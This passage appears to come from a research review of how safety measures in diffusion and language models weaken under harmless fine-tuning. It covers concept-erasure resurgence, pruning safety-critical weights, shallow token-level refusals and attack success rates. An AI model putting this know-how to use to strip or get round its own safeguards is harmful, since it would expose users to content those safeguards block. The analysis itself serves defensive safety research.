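The prompts in the tests above named the erased concept, but Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that erased objects appeared when the prompt didn't mention them, which they call incidental resurgence. They had used MACE to erase five kinds of object, including cars, while keeping airplanes. After fine-tuning, the prompt "A photo of an airplane" produced an image of a car.

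After fine-tuning, erased objects rarely began to appear in response to prompts for objects the model was supposed to keep. In tests with 2,000 such prompts, the highest rate was 0.77 per cent, or about 15 pictures, for SDD. The count includes only pictures that changed from not showing an erased object to showing one, so random mistakes by the image classifier would only raise it. The rates also do not track ordinary resurgence. UCE, which otherwise held up well, reached 0.37 per cent, while EraseDiff and Scissorhands, which lost nearly all of their object erasure, had no cases.

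A stray car is harmless, but the return of erased nudity would be more serious because a user who typed an innocent prompt would not expect it.

### Nudity after training on cartoons

Kim and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on three sets of cartoon pictures. The Pokémon set contains no people. People do appear in the Naruto set and in a set of illustrations from the website Danbooru, some of which are mildly suggestive. They excluded nudity from all three sets and checked the pictures by hand.

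They tested each model on four groups of prompts, two that ask for nudity outright and two that are suggestive or ambiguous. The table shows the average percentage of pictures in which NudeNet detected exposed body parts. In the LoRA rows, both the erasure and the later customization used LoRA.

| Erasure method | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
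| None | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| ESD, full fine-tuning | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 | 27.4 |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| SDD, full fine-tuning | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 24.8 |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 | 29.1 |

The top row is a control. Cartoon training made the original model slightly less likely to produce nudity, so the increases in the other rows must come from weakened erasure, not from anything the cartoons added. ESD originally lowered the nudity rate by 45 points, but after training on Danbooru, the erased model was only 12.5 points below an unerased model with the same training.

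Danbooru is weaker evidence of resurgence than that comparison suggests, because the pictures themselves had some effect. When Kim and colleagues also tried ordinary prompts that describe people and should not produce nudity, Danbooru training raised the unerased model's nudity rate from 14 to 23 per cent. Pokémon is better evidence of resurgence from unrelated data, but its effect was smaller, at 6.3 points for fully tuned ESD and 10.5 for fully tuned SDD.

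Ordinary prompts also became more likely to produce nudity in the erased models. For fully tuned ESD, the rate of detected nudity on these prompts rose from 1 to 11 per cent after training on Naruto, about the same as the 12 per cent for the unerased model with the same training. NudeNet sometimes mistakes balls and fruit for breasts, and Kim and colleagues warn against giving much weight to small differences, but a rise of ten points is fairly large.

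Other erased content came back as well. A fully tuned ESD model meant to avoid harmful imagery in general produced it for an average of 46.9 per cent of test prompts before the cartoon training and 65.3 per cent afterwards. Van Gogh's style also partly returned, although this was hard to measure because the model was learning to draw cartoons at the same time. Kim and colleagues add that DreamBooth training on photographs of one person could make a model produce nude pictures of that person even after nudity had been erased from it. They withheld those results for ethical reasons.

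Nudity appeared early in training, before the images had taken on much of the cartoon style, so stopping as soon as the style looks right does not prevent it. With very small training sets, the rate of nudity rose quickly and later fell as the model began to reproduce its few training images.

### When LoRA changes little

The safeguard hardly weakened when Kim and colleagues took a model in which ESD had changed all the weights and customized it on Pokémon with LoRA. The share of pictures that NudeNet classified as unsafe overall fell from 9.20 to 8.92 per cent, while its measure of exposed body parts rose slightly, from 1.80 to 2.28 per cent. When both the erasure and the customization were LoRAs, the unsafe share rose from 3.90 to 20.02 per cent.

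This matters because many users choose LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. Developers could recommend it only if it were generally harmless after a full erasure, and another result suggests it isn't. Suriyakumar and colleagues also used LoRA to customize their ESD models, and the rate of recognizable celebrities rose from 14.4 to 95.0 per cent. The training data may explain the difference, since portraits are closer to an erased celebrity than Pokémon are to a naked body. The Pokémon result comes from a single dataset, which isn't enough to show that LoRA is safe.

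### Tests of more methods

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned erased models on ten concepts in sequence. They report that erased concepts returned even when the new training used general or unrelated prompts. Aladawi and colleagues then used the same kind of sequence, from concepts close to the erased one to more distant ones, with two targets, golf balls and Van Gogh's style.

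Suriyakumar and colleagues had trained on generated pictures. If such pictures come from the original model, they may carry traces of what it could do before the erasure. Aladawi and colleagues also avoided this possible flaw by generating their pictures with a different model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and some concepts still returned.

A concept counted as revived once a classifier recognized it in at least 30 per cent of the pictures and its CLIP score came close to the original model's. UCE had failed to remove golf balls, so there were seven successful erasures to test, and the concept revived in three of them. With the version of ESD that changes everything except the cross-attention layers, the golf ball returned almost immediately and Van Gogh returned later in the sequence. With the version that changes only the cross-attention layers, the golf ball returned but Van Gogh did not.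 Receler, which adds small modules trained to withstand evasive prompts, kept both concepts erased.

Some erasures passed even though their rates rose. UCE's rate for Van Gogh went from 11 to as much as 24 per cent, and Receler's for the golf ball went from about 5 to 20. Only Receler's erasure of Van Gogh stayed at zero. The golf-ball rates are all multiples of five, so each is probably based on about 20 pictures, and a different threshold could have changed which erasures passed. The golf ball's early return is also weak evidence that fine-tuning on any data can restore an erased concept, because it followed training on the most closely related concepts.

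Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, tested five ways of erasing sexual content. They fine-tuned each model on selected harmless pictures from a public collection, either DreamBench++ or DiffusionDB, and measured how often prompts from a standard test set produced nudity. The unerased model produced nudity 36.0 per cent of the time.

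| Method | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| LCFDSD-NG | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% |
| LCFDSD-LT | 18.3% | 24.7% | 28.3% |

SafeGen lost most of its effect after fine-tuning on either collection. AdvUnlearn's result is the most surprising in the table. Its developers trained it against adversarial prompts, which use unusual wording to get around an erasure. It began with by far the lowest rate, yet after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB it did worse than ESD. Resistance to adversarial prompts evidently does not carry over to changes in the weights. The two LCFDSD variants come from work on resisting deliberate retraining with harmful images, and they also became less effective after fine-tuning on harmless ones.

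All five methods did worse on DiffusionDB, a collection of pictures people made with Stable Diffusion. Training on it may therefore have drawn the models back towards the original, an effect Aladawi and colleagues tried to avoid. DreamBench++ may be the fairer test, and the rates still rose by 6 to 20 points there.

Li and colleagues ran these comparisons to show the need for their own defence, so they had a reason to expect competing methods to be fragile. But they used the original developers' models or code and averaged three runs. They also customized the unerased model in four other ways, and its nudity rate stayed between 32 and 37 per cent. As in the cartoon experiments, customization added little new nudity when nothing had been erased from the model.

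### The SPQR benchmark

The widest comparison comes from Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, a benchmark named after its four measures: safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness. It covers eleven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Safety is the harm score before customization, turned round so that higher is better. Robustness is supposed to capture how much the harm score h rises afterwards:

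R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ), where Δ = h after fine-tuning − h before

By this formula, a model that does not change should score 0.5, and a model could approach 1 only if customization made it much safer. The published scores don't fit the formula. SalUn's safety score of 0.998 corresponds to a harm score of 0.2 out of 100, which can fall by no more than 0.2, so its robustness could not exceed about 0.55. The paper reports 0.726 in one test and 1.000 in another. The overall score of the winning method, RECE, is also inconsistent, at 0.608 in the text and 0.956 in the main table. The ranking of methods may still be informative, and Alam and colleagues advise reading the overall scores as a ranking, but a robustness score does not show how many more harmful pictures to expect.

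After full fine-tuning on everyday photographs, RECE and the method it builds on, UCE, were the most robust, while AdvUnlearn and Forget-Me-Not were the least. The results for UCE and AdvUnlearn agree with the other studies. EraseDiff is harder to rank because it tied for third here but lost nearly all of its erasure in the object tests of Suriyakumar and colleagues. Before customization, its images had the worst quality of all eleven methods, so its safety score at that point may partly reflect damage to the model.

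The damage depended considerably on the kind of training data. Alam and colleagues used ordinary photographs with captions translated into Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi, and these did more damage on average than photographs with English captions for nine of the eleven methods. ESD's robustness score was 0.684 with English captions and 0.291 with translated ones. The pictures were of the same general kind, so the change in wording probably caused the difference. Artistic images, the closest match to a user's style customization, did more damage than medical scans for nine methods.

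LoRA again looked gentler for most methods. Of three kinds of fine-tuning, it did the least damage, or tied for the least, for seven of the eleven methods. For ESD the score was 0.950 with LoRA against 0.684 with full fine-tuning, which fits the contrary result of Kim and colleagues. For AdvUnlearn and UCE, though, LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning. The comparison is also uneven because the LoRA models went through their training data far fewer times. In a separate test of four methods, higher-rank LoRAs, which can make more complex changes, eroded safety more.

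A user would probably not notice this loss of safety from the pictures. After fine-tuning on the everyday photographs, image quality improved for all eleven methods, and the match between prompt and picture improved or stayed the same. Repeating the original erasure can reverse at least part of the loss, but only users who know about the erasure can do this. It restored 86 per cent of the earlier safety level for RECE, 81 per cent for ESD and 60 per cent for Forget-Me-Not.

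Alam and colleagues compared their automatic safety judge with three human annotators on 250 images. The judge wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the safe images and missed about 11 per cent of the unsafe ones. Errors of that size could make the ranking of methods with similar scores unreliable, but they are too small to explain the gap between RECE and AdvUnlearn.

### Newer image models

Most of this evidence comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use a different architecture and a different training objective, flow matching, in which the model learns a path from noise to picture that is as straight as possible. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that older erasure methods such as ESD and UCE often carry over poorly to these models. One difficulty is that FLUX.1 uses a text encoder that represents whole sentences, whereas earlier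 methods could work with the vectors of individual words.

Alam and colleagues nevertheless obtained high initial safety scores with ESD and UCE on both newer models. Harmless fine-tuning produced much the same pattern as before. With everyday photographs, ESD's robustness was 0.559 on Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.682 on FLUX.1, against 0.684 on version 1.5. UCE scored higher than ESD on each model, and captions in other languages again did the most damage. Changing the architecture does not seem to solve the problem, but the evidence covers only two methods and relies on a flawed formula.

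Kim and colleagues tested FLUX.1 as released, without erasing any concepts themselves. When the prompt asked for a portrait "signed by the artist", signatures appeared in 3 per cent of images before fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures and in 25 per cent afterwards. The Pokémon pictures contain no signatures, so the released model must already have been able to produce them. Kim and colleagues also saw explicit pictures more often after the same kind of training, but they give only selected examples and no rate.

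It is uncertain whether the signatures count as a lost safeguard, because the developer of FLUX.1 has not published what it did to make the model safe. The developer may have suppressed signatures deliberately, or they may have become rare because the final training used clean, high-quality images.

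## Whether safety has a place of its own in the weights

Safety tuning and customization train the same set of weights, and nothing in a downloaded file marks the ones that safety tuning adjusted. The two stages often use different methods, and a model can lose its refusals even when the developer used DPO and the customer used supervised fine-tuning. Both stages use gradient descent, but this explains little by itself because nearly every neural network is trained that way.

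When safety shares weights with other behavior, fine-tuning that behavior can weaken safety but doesn't always. Suppose a tiny model decides whether to refuse by multiplying two features of the prompt by two weights, w = (1, 1), and adding the results. A harmful prompt with features (1, 2) gets a refusal score of 3. A user then trains the model to be more forthcoming on a harmless prompt with features (2, 0). One gradient step subtracts half of those features from the weights, leaving (0, 1), and the harmful prompt's score falls to 2. If the harmless prompt's features were (2, −1) instead, the same step would leave weights of (0, 1.5). Both weights would change, but the harmful prompt would still score 3 because the two prompts' feature vectors are at right angles (1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0).

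Locking the directions in the weights that safety depends on would work only if customization rarely needs to change them. If every kind of learning changes them, locking them would also stop the model from learning anything new.

### Refusals as a matter of style

One early reason to expect overlap was the idea that alignment, the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful and harmless assistant, mostly teaches style. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, the first stage on raw text, and alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better for 43 per cent of prompts. Only 13 of the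 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, but the model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had an aligned Llama-2 chat model write answers, then checked how the original pretrained model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The pretrained model ranked 77.7 per cent of the tokens first and 92.2 per cent among its top three. The rest were often style words, such as "Thank" and "However", or parts of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The two models differed most at the start of an answer.

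If a refusal depends largely on how an answer opens, training in a new style could easily disturb it, since style also affects openings. But counting the tokens that alignment changes understates its effect, because one "sorry" can determine everything that follows. The count also doesn't identify the weights responsible.

The hypothesis has held up poorly as a claim about abilities. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that scores on tasks such as mathematics keep improving as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, and calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". The hypothesis has held up better as a claim about refusals. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), Chen, Perin and colleagues trained a correction to the last matrix of a pretrained Llama-2 model, keeping the rest of the model fixed, so that it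 would imitate its aligned version. That matrix converts the model's final internal vector into a score for each possible token.

| Llama-2 7B | Harmful requests answered | School maths correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 66% | 3.7% |
| Pretrained, with corrected last matrix | 0% | 14.0% |
| Aligned chat version | 0% | 23.0% |
| Pretrained, tuned with the LIMA approach | 84% | 5.8% |

The correction reproduced all of the refusals but only about half of the gain in mathematics. The last row suggests that Zhou and colleagues' 30 prompts made their approach look better than it is, because in this test it made the model answer more harmful requests than before.

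One matrix can therefore produce refusals, but the chat model may not keep its refusals there, because its other layers also differ from the pretrained model's. The corrected matrix also depends on those layers to represent harmful and harmless prompts differently, though it can still work after some changes to them. When Chen and colleagues attached such a correction to a model that had lost its safety training, the correction restored 88 per cent of the effect of alignment.

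The latest version of the hypothesis replaces "superficial" with a measurable quantity. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T, for a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program P that uses the model to reach a score of δ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

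They found programs as small as 151 kilobytes that gave strong performance on some tasks. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not refusals. Even if a refusal needed only a few kilobytes, it might not occupy a small part of the model, because the program could consist of a few training examples, and training on those could change every weight.

### The search for a safety subspace

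Ponkshe and colleagues searched the weights directly. They used two Llama models and three Qwen models for which both the pretrained and the aligned weights are public. Subtracting one from the other gives the change that alignment made to each matrix:

Δ_A = W_aligned − W_pretrained

Singular value decomposition breaks this change into simple parts, ordered by size:

Δ_A = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U are directions at right angles to one another, and the numbers in Σ give the amount of change along each. The first k columns, written U_k, span the candidate safety subspace. For any later update Δ_T, the part inside this subspace is P_kΔ_T, where P_k = U_kU_kᵀ. The energy-kept ratio is the share of the update that lies inside, with each entry squared before adding:

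E_k = ‖P_kΔ_T‖² / ‖Δ_T‖²

Suppose, for example, that alignment added 3 to both entries in the top row of a 2 by 2 matrix and 4 to both entries in the bottom row. Each column changed by (3, 4), so the whole change lies along one direction, u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Later training on mathematics changes the first column by (2, 1) and leaves the second alone. The component of this update along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the part inside the subspace spanned by u is 2u, or (1.2, 1.6), and the part outside is (0.8, −0.6). The squared length is 4 inside the subspace and 2² + 1² = 5 in total, so the energy-kept ratio is 4/5 = 0.8, compared with an average of 0.5 for a random direction.

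Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each aligned model on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. The harmful update had no more of its energy in the subspace than the mathematics update, though it should have had more if the subspace were specific to safety. For both updates, the share of energy in the subspace rose in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for random subspaces.

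However, the directions differed in their effects. The researchers kept only the part of each update inside the subspace, added it to the aligned model and tested the result. The table compares the half of the directions along which alignment had changed the weights most with a random half. It shows how many percentage points mathematics accuracy rose after the mathematics update, and how much the average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose after the harmful update.

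| Model | Maths: full update | Maths: top half | Maths: random half | Harm: full update | Harm: top half | Harm: random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 23 | 12 | 10 | 1.27 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2 7B | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 11 | 4 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

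In every model, the top half kept more of both the mathematics gain and the rise in harm than the random half did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update has a strong effect in these directions, and that they amplify useful and harmful learning equally. The figures support the claim that the directions amplify both, but "equally" seems too strong. In Llama-2, the top half kept 52 per cent of the rise in harm, against 21 per cent for the random half, and 60 per cent of the mathematics gain, against 50 per cent. In the largest Qwen model, the top half's advantage was larger for mathematics, though the mathematics gains are so small that rounding could account for much of the difference.

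The researchers also fine-tuned the models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, then removed the part of the update inside the subspace. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together, which weakens the case for defences that filter updates this way.

A further test needed no candidate subspace. It took the main directions of two updates, Q₁ and Q₂, with k₁ and k₂ directions respectively, and measured their overlap:

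overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The result is 0 when the two sets are at right angles and 1 when they span the same space. If each set has only one direction, the result is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random sets of 41 directions would overlap by about 0.01.

Alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so if safety had its own subspace, their updates should overlap more than other pairs do. Every pair overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates never overlapped the most in any layer of any model. Overall, the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update. The pattern also held in a small Llama model whose safety training used DPO. In the models' internal activity, two sets of harmful prompts were also sometimes less alike than harmful prompts and mathematics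 problems.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the alignment update contains everything the developer taught the model after pretraining, including how to hold a conversation, so its largest directions unsurprisingly serve general purposes. Second, Ponkshe and colleagues tried to isolate safety by fine-tuning pretrained models on safe answers alone, but this lowered Llama-2 7B's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas Meta's chat version scored 1.74. An update that adds so little safety is weak evidence of where strong refusals are in the weights.

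The method also ranks directions by how far the weights moved, so it could miss a small change with a large effect. Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that it considers only linear subspaces. They also accept that researchers can find a direction in a finished model's internal activity that turns refusals on or off, but they argue that this direction may serve other purposes too and may shift when someone fine-tunes the model.

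### Removing 3 per cent of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in Llama-2's chat models contributed to refusals and to ordinary answers. They then deleted weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Deleting less than 3 per cent of the weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90 per cent, while average accuracy on six standard tests, originally 0.58, stayed above 0.5.

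Random guessing would score about 0.375 on these tests, since three offer two answers and three usually offer four. A fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.5 would therefore remove nearly two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Deleting low-rank components of the matrices separated safety from accuracy more clearly. In one such test, the attack success rate reached 71 per cent while accuracy stayed at 0.58. Both attack success rates measure how often the model's answers contained no refusal phrases.

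In the same study, Wei and colleagues deleted the weights that mattered most for refusals, without sparing those that ordinary answers needed, and accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. This is strong evidence that many of the weights most important for safety are also important for everything else. The well-known 3 per cent figure counts only the safety weights left after excluding the shared ones.

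The overlap was greater in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, than in the layers that process each token separately. Many attention heads (the parallel units in an attention layer) also carried information about harmfulness. For over half of the heads, a simple classifier using only that head's activity could tell harmful instructions from harmless ones more than 95 per cent of the time. But deleting the most informative heads separated safety from general ability less well than deleting selected weights did.

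Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, found a similar division among whole neurons and channels, which they call units. In the chat version of Llama-2 7B, they classified 1.3 per cent of units as serving safety alone, 13.3 per cent as serving general ability alone and about 71 per cent as serving both. The rest seemed to do little for either. Removing the safety-only units lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. It also raised the attack success rate from 18 to 84 per cent when the model had no system prompt, but only from 3 to 19 per cent when it had one. With a system prompt, then, the remaining units could still produce most refusals. Llama-3 8B depended more on its safety-only units, and removing them raised the rate from 2 to 80 per cent even with a system prompt.

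Li and Kim also reclassified the units after harmless fine-tuning on Dolly and found that more than half of the safety-only units had become shared. So even if safety has some weights of its own, customization can put them to other uses.

### Vital to safety, but not only to safety

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Wei and colleagues looked for the weights that refusals need, while Ponkshe and colleagues looked for the directions in which training moves the weights most. A small group of weights could be essential to refusals and contribute little to those directions. Springer and colleagues take the 3 per cent result as a sign that a small sensitive subspace exists.

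A direction that is vital to safety can also serve other abilities. Refusing a request for the steps of a fraud depends on interpreting the request, recognizing fraud as harmful and writing a suitable reply. Interpreting and writing are general abilities, and a change to either can disrupt the refusal. The safety-only weights may be just one part of this process, in which case protecting them would leave the other parts open to change.

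If that is right, freezing the safety weights during customization should help only partly. Wei and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning on small samples of Alpaca. With the smallest sample, freezing the 48 per cent of the model's weights chosen for their importance to safety cut the attack success rate from 53 to 34 per cent. With the largest, the rate was 94 per cent whether or not those weights were frozen, and freezing 67 per cent of the weights lowered it only to 89 per cent. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights.

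Li and Kim had more success by freezing units. With nothing frozen, Alpaca training left 16.1 per cent of Llama-2's answers with the worst harm score, the same figure that Qi and colleagues reported. Freezing the safety-only units and a small share of the shared ones reduced this to 7.2 per cent. Freezing the safety-only units and all the shared ones reduced it to 4.5 per cent, so training only the units that their test had not linked to safety still did some damage.

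The two experiments probably had different results because the unprotected training did far more damage in one than in the other. Li and Kim measured failures on AdvBench by counting responses without refusal phrases, and found that Alpaca training raised the failure rate to only 5.3 per cent. In Wei and colleagues' runs with the same model, the rate was as high as 94 per cent. Freezing weights may limit mild erosion of safety but not severe erosion. Neither result suggests that a developer could freeze a small part of the model and safely let users change the rest.

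### Direct edits and gradient-trained erasure

Concept erasure in image models allows a rough test of whether it matters that a safeguard was trained by gradient descent. Celebrities erased with UCE, a method that calculates the new weights directly, barely returned after fine-tuning (0.1 to 0.4 per cent), while ESD, which uses gradient descent, lost almost all of its erasure. MACE, which combines the two approaches, fell in between. Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that UCE resists resurgence partly because it maps the erased name directly to a more general concept.

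UCE and ESD can also differ in which layers they change, but that can't explain the whole gap in resistance between them. UCE edits only the cross-attention layers, and a change confined to a few layers might be easier to preserve. However, ESD also changed only those layers in most of the main tests, and letting it change all the weights made it only slightly more resistant.

UCE models were also customized differently, through full fine-tuning rather than the LoRA used for most of the others. Suriyakumar and colleagues checked whether this mattered by customizing UCE models with LoRA as well, and found no resurgence. They then fully fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers, which UCE had edited. With 100 erased celebrities, the rate was 0.1 per cent both before and after, so the safeguard survived training that could have overwritten it.

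The results for unsafe content are weak evidence about durability, because UCE had removed so little of it to begin with. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of inappropriate pictures rose from 65.2 to 71.5 per cent after customization. UCE changes how the model interprets particular words, which suits removing a celebrity's name. It is less suited to removing violence, because a prompt can describe a fight without using any of the listed words. Refusals in language models are more like the violence case, since they have to cover requests worded in countless ways.

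The toy model at the start of this section may explain why the erased names stayed erased. If d is the difference between the word vectors of an erased name and its general replacement, UCE produces a matrix W for which Wd is close to zero. A gradient step on a caption word with vector c changes W by a multiple of gcᵀ, where g depends on the model's error, and so changes Wd by the same multiple of g(c · d). If the captions' word vectors are nearly at right angles to d, the name stays erased even if W changes a lot. ESD trains the model's response to a whole prompt, so more of its change may lie in directions that other captions share. Suriyakumar and colleagues did not measure these angles, so this explanation is a guess.

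They do offer a proof about overlap, for a simplified diffusion model with a single matrix. It gives a lower limit on the part of the fine-tuning gradient that falls in the erased subspace C:

‖P_C∇L‖ ≥ 2√(1 − α) · √γ

Here α is lower when the training picture contains more noise, and γ is the smallest overlap between C and any of the directions used in fine-tuning. If even one of those directions is at right angles to C, γ is zero, and the formula shows only that the gradient's length is at least zero, which is true of any gradient. The proof therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that any overlap, even a partial one, makes some resurgence inevitable.

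Calculating the weights directly probably isn't what makes UCE's edits durable. UCE minimizes a sum of squared errors, and gradient descent on the same problem would, given enough steps, reach essentially the same matrices, which would be just as durable. The seven methods that Suriyakumar and colleagues tested differ in their targets as well as their procedures, so UCE's success with celebrities is not evidence that gradient descent itself makes a safeguard fragile. A fairer comparison would give both procedures the same target and the same layers, then customize the two models identically.

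## Whether safety tuning removes an ability or only suppresses it

The second premise is that safety tuning suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. In research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular data, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the data. By that standard, an ability has been removed if the model can regain it no more easily than a model that never had it. Otherwise, the ability is only suppressed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, sorts methods by whether they are meant to remove or suppress, and notes that removal often means changing every weight. Refusal training is meant only to suppress, since a chatbot has to interpret a question about poisons to refuse it.

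Ordinary safety tests cannot distinguish removal from suppression, because the model doesn't give the harmful answer in either case. How quickly the model relearns the ability is more informative, since a suppressed ability should return with less training than a new one needs. Traces of the ability inside the model would also point to suppression. Researchers have also looked at how easily refusals lost through customization can be restored. If a few examples are enough, customization probably did not remove the ability to refuse, but this does not show that safety tuning had left the harmful ability in place.

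### The first few words of an answer

Safety tuning may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. In their tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a chat version of Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable".

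The pretrained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma had no safety training, but they rarely gave harmful answers when made to continue from the opening of a refusal. Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests when it wrote the whole answer itself, and to 2.1 per cent when the answer already began "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the figure fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. A model can learn from ordinary text that people who write those words rarely go on to give instructions. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers begin.

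To find out whether real safety tuning takes this shortcut, the researchers ran harmful answers through the aligned and pretrained versions of each model. At every token they compared the two sets of predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log[P(t)/Q(t)]

Here P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the aligned and pretrained models give to token t, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the only possible first tokens are "Sorry" and "First". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the pretrained model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is then 0.9 log 9 − 0.1 log 9, or about 1.76. If the two models gave the same probabilities, it would be 0. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

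Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next words much as the pretrained model does. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.8 in the pretrained model, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.4. If safety tuning cuts the opening's probability to 0.001 and leaves the second number unchanged, the whole answer's probability drops to 0.0008. Customization that raises the opening's probability to 0.3 brings it back up to 0.24, even if the new data contains nothing about the harmful topic.

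Qi and colleagues blame the way developers train refusals. People don't naturally write training examples in which an assistant starts to explain a crime, then stops and refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so there is little for the training to penalize at that point.

They also fine-tuned models under a constraint that mainly kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. Ordinary fine-tuning on chat summaries raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent. With the constraint, the rate reached only 3.2 per cent, and the summaries were nearly as good. For a dataset of database queries, the rates were 15.4 per cent without the constraint and 3.2 per cent with it. Protecting so few tokens would not have helped this much if Llama's refusals had depended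 heavily on later tokens. The Gemma results are weak evidence either way, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data never raised Gemma's rate above 2.9 per cent.

Developers can train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. When researchers trained Llama-2 this way and gave it the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it completed the answer in 2.8 per cent of cases, down from 42.1 per cent. This training still suppresses the ability, though at more points in the answer, because learning to stop partway does not remove the ability to write the rest.

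These measurements used models from 2023 and 2024, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety tuning of current models as shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports, however, that a model's internal activity contains a usable signal of harm even deep into a harmful answer, while the model continues to write it. The study inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn at different points in an answer and read the model's internal activity there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as the answer went on.

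### A hundred harmless examples

Guo and colleagues extend the argument to the model's weights. In their routing account, customization disturbs the last part of the route from a harmful request to a refusal. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 examples from Alpaca, starting from both the released models and versions given extra refusal training. The table gives the attack success rate on 330 harmful requests and the score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

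| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama, about 10,000 extra | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen, 256 extra | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen, about 10,000 extra | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

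The often-quoted 85.7 per cent is the worst of six cases and comes from full fine-tuning. The same model reached 24.5 per cent with LoRA. The method of safety training mattered less. A version of Llama aligned with DPO still went from 0 to 67.0 per cent. Choosing harmless examples that conflicted less with safety reduced the damage in most cases, but much of it remained.

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which is more accurate for Qwen than for Llama. Random guessing scores about 25 per cent on MMLU, so the Llama model with the highest attack success rate lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Qwen with 256 extra examples lost only three points while its attack success rate rose to 72.4 per cent, which is better evidence that a model can lose its refusals and keep most of its other abilities.

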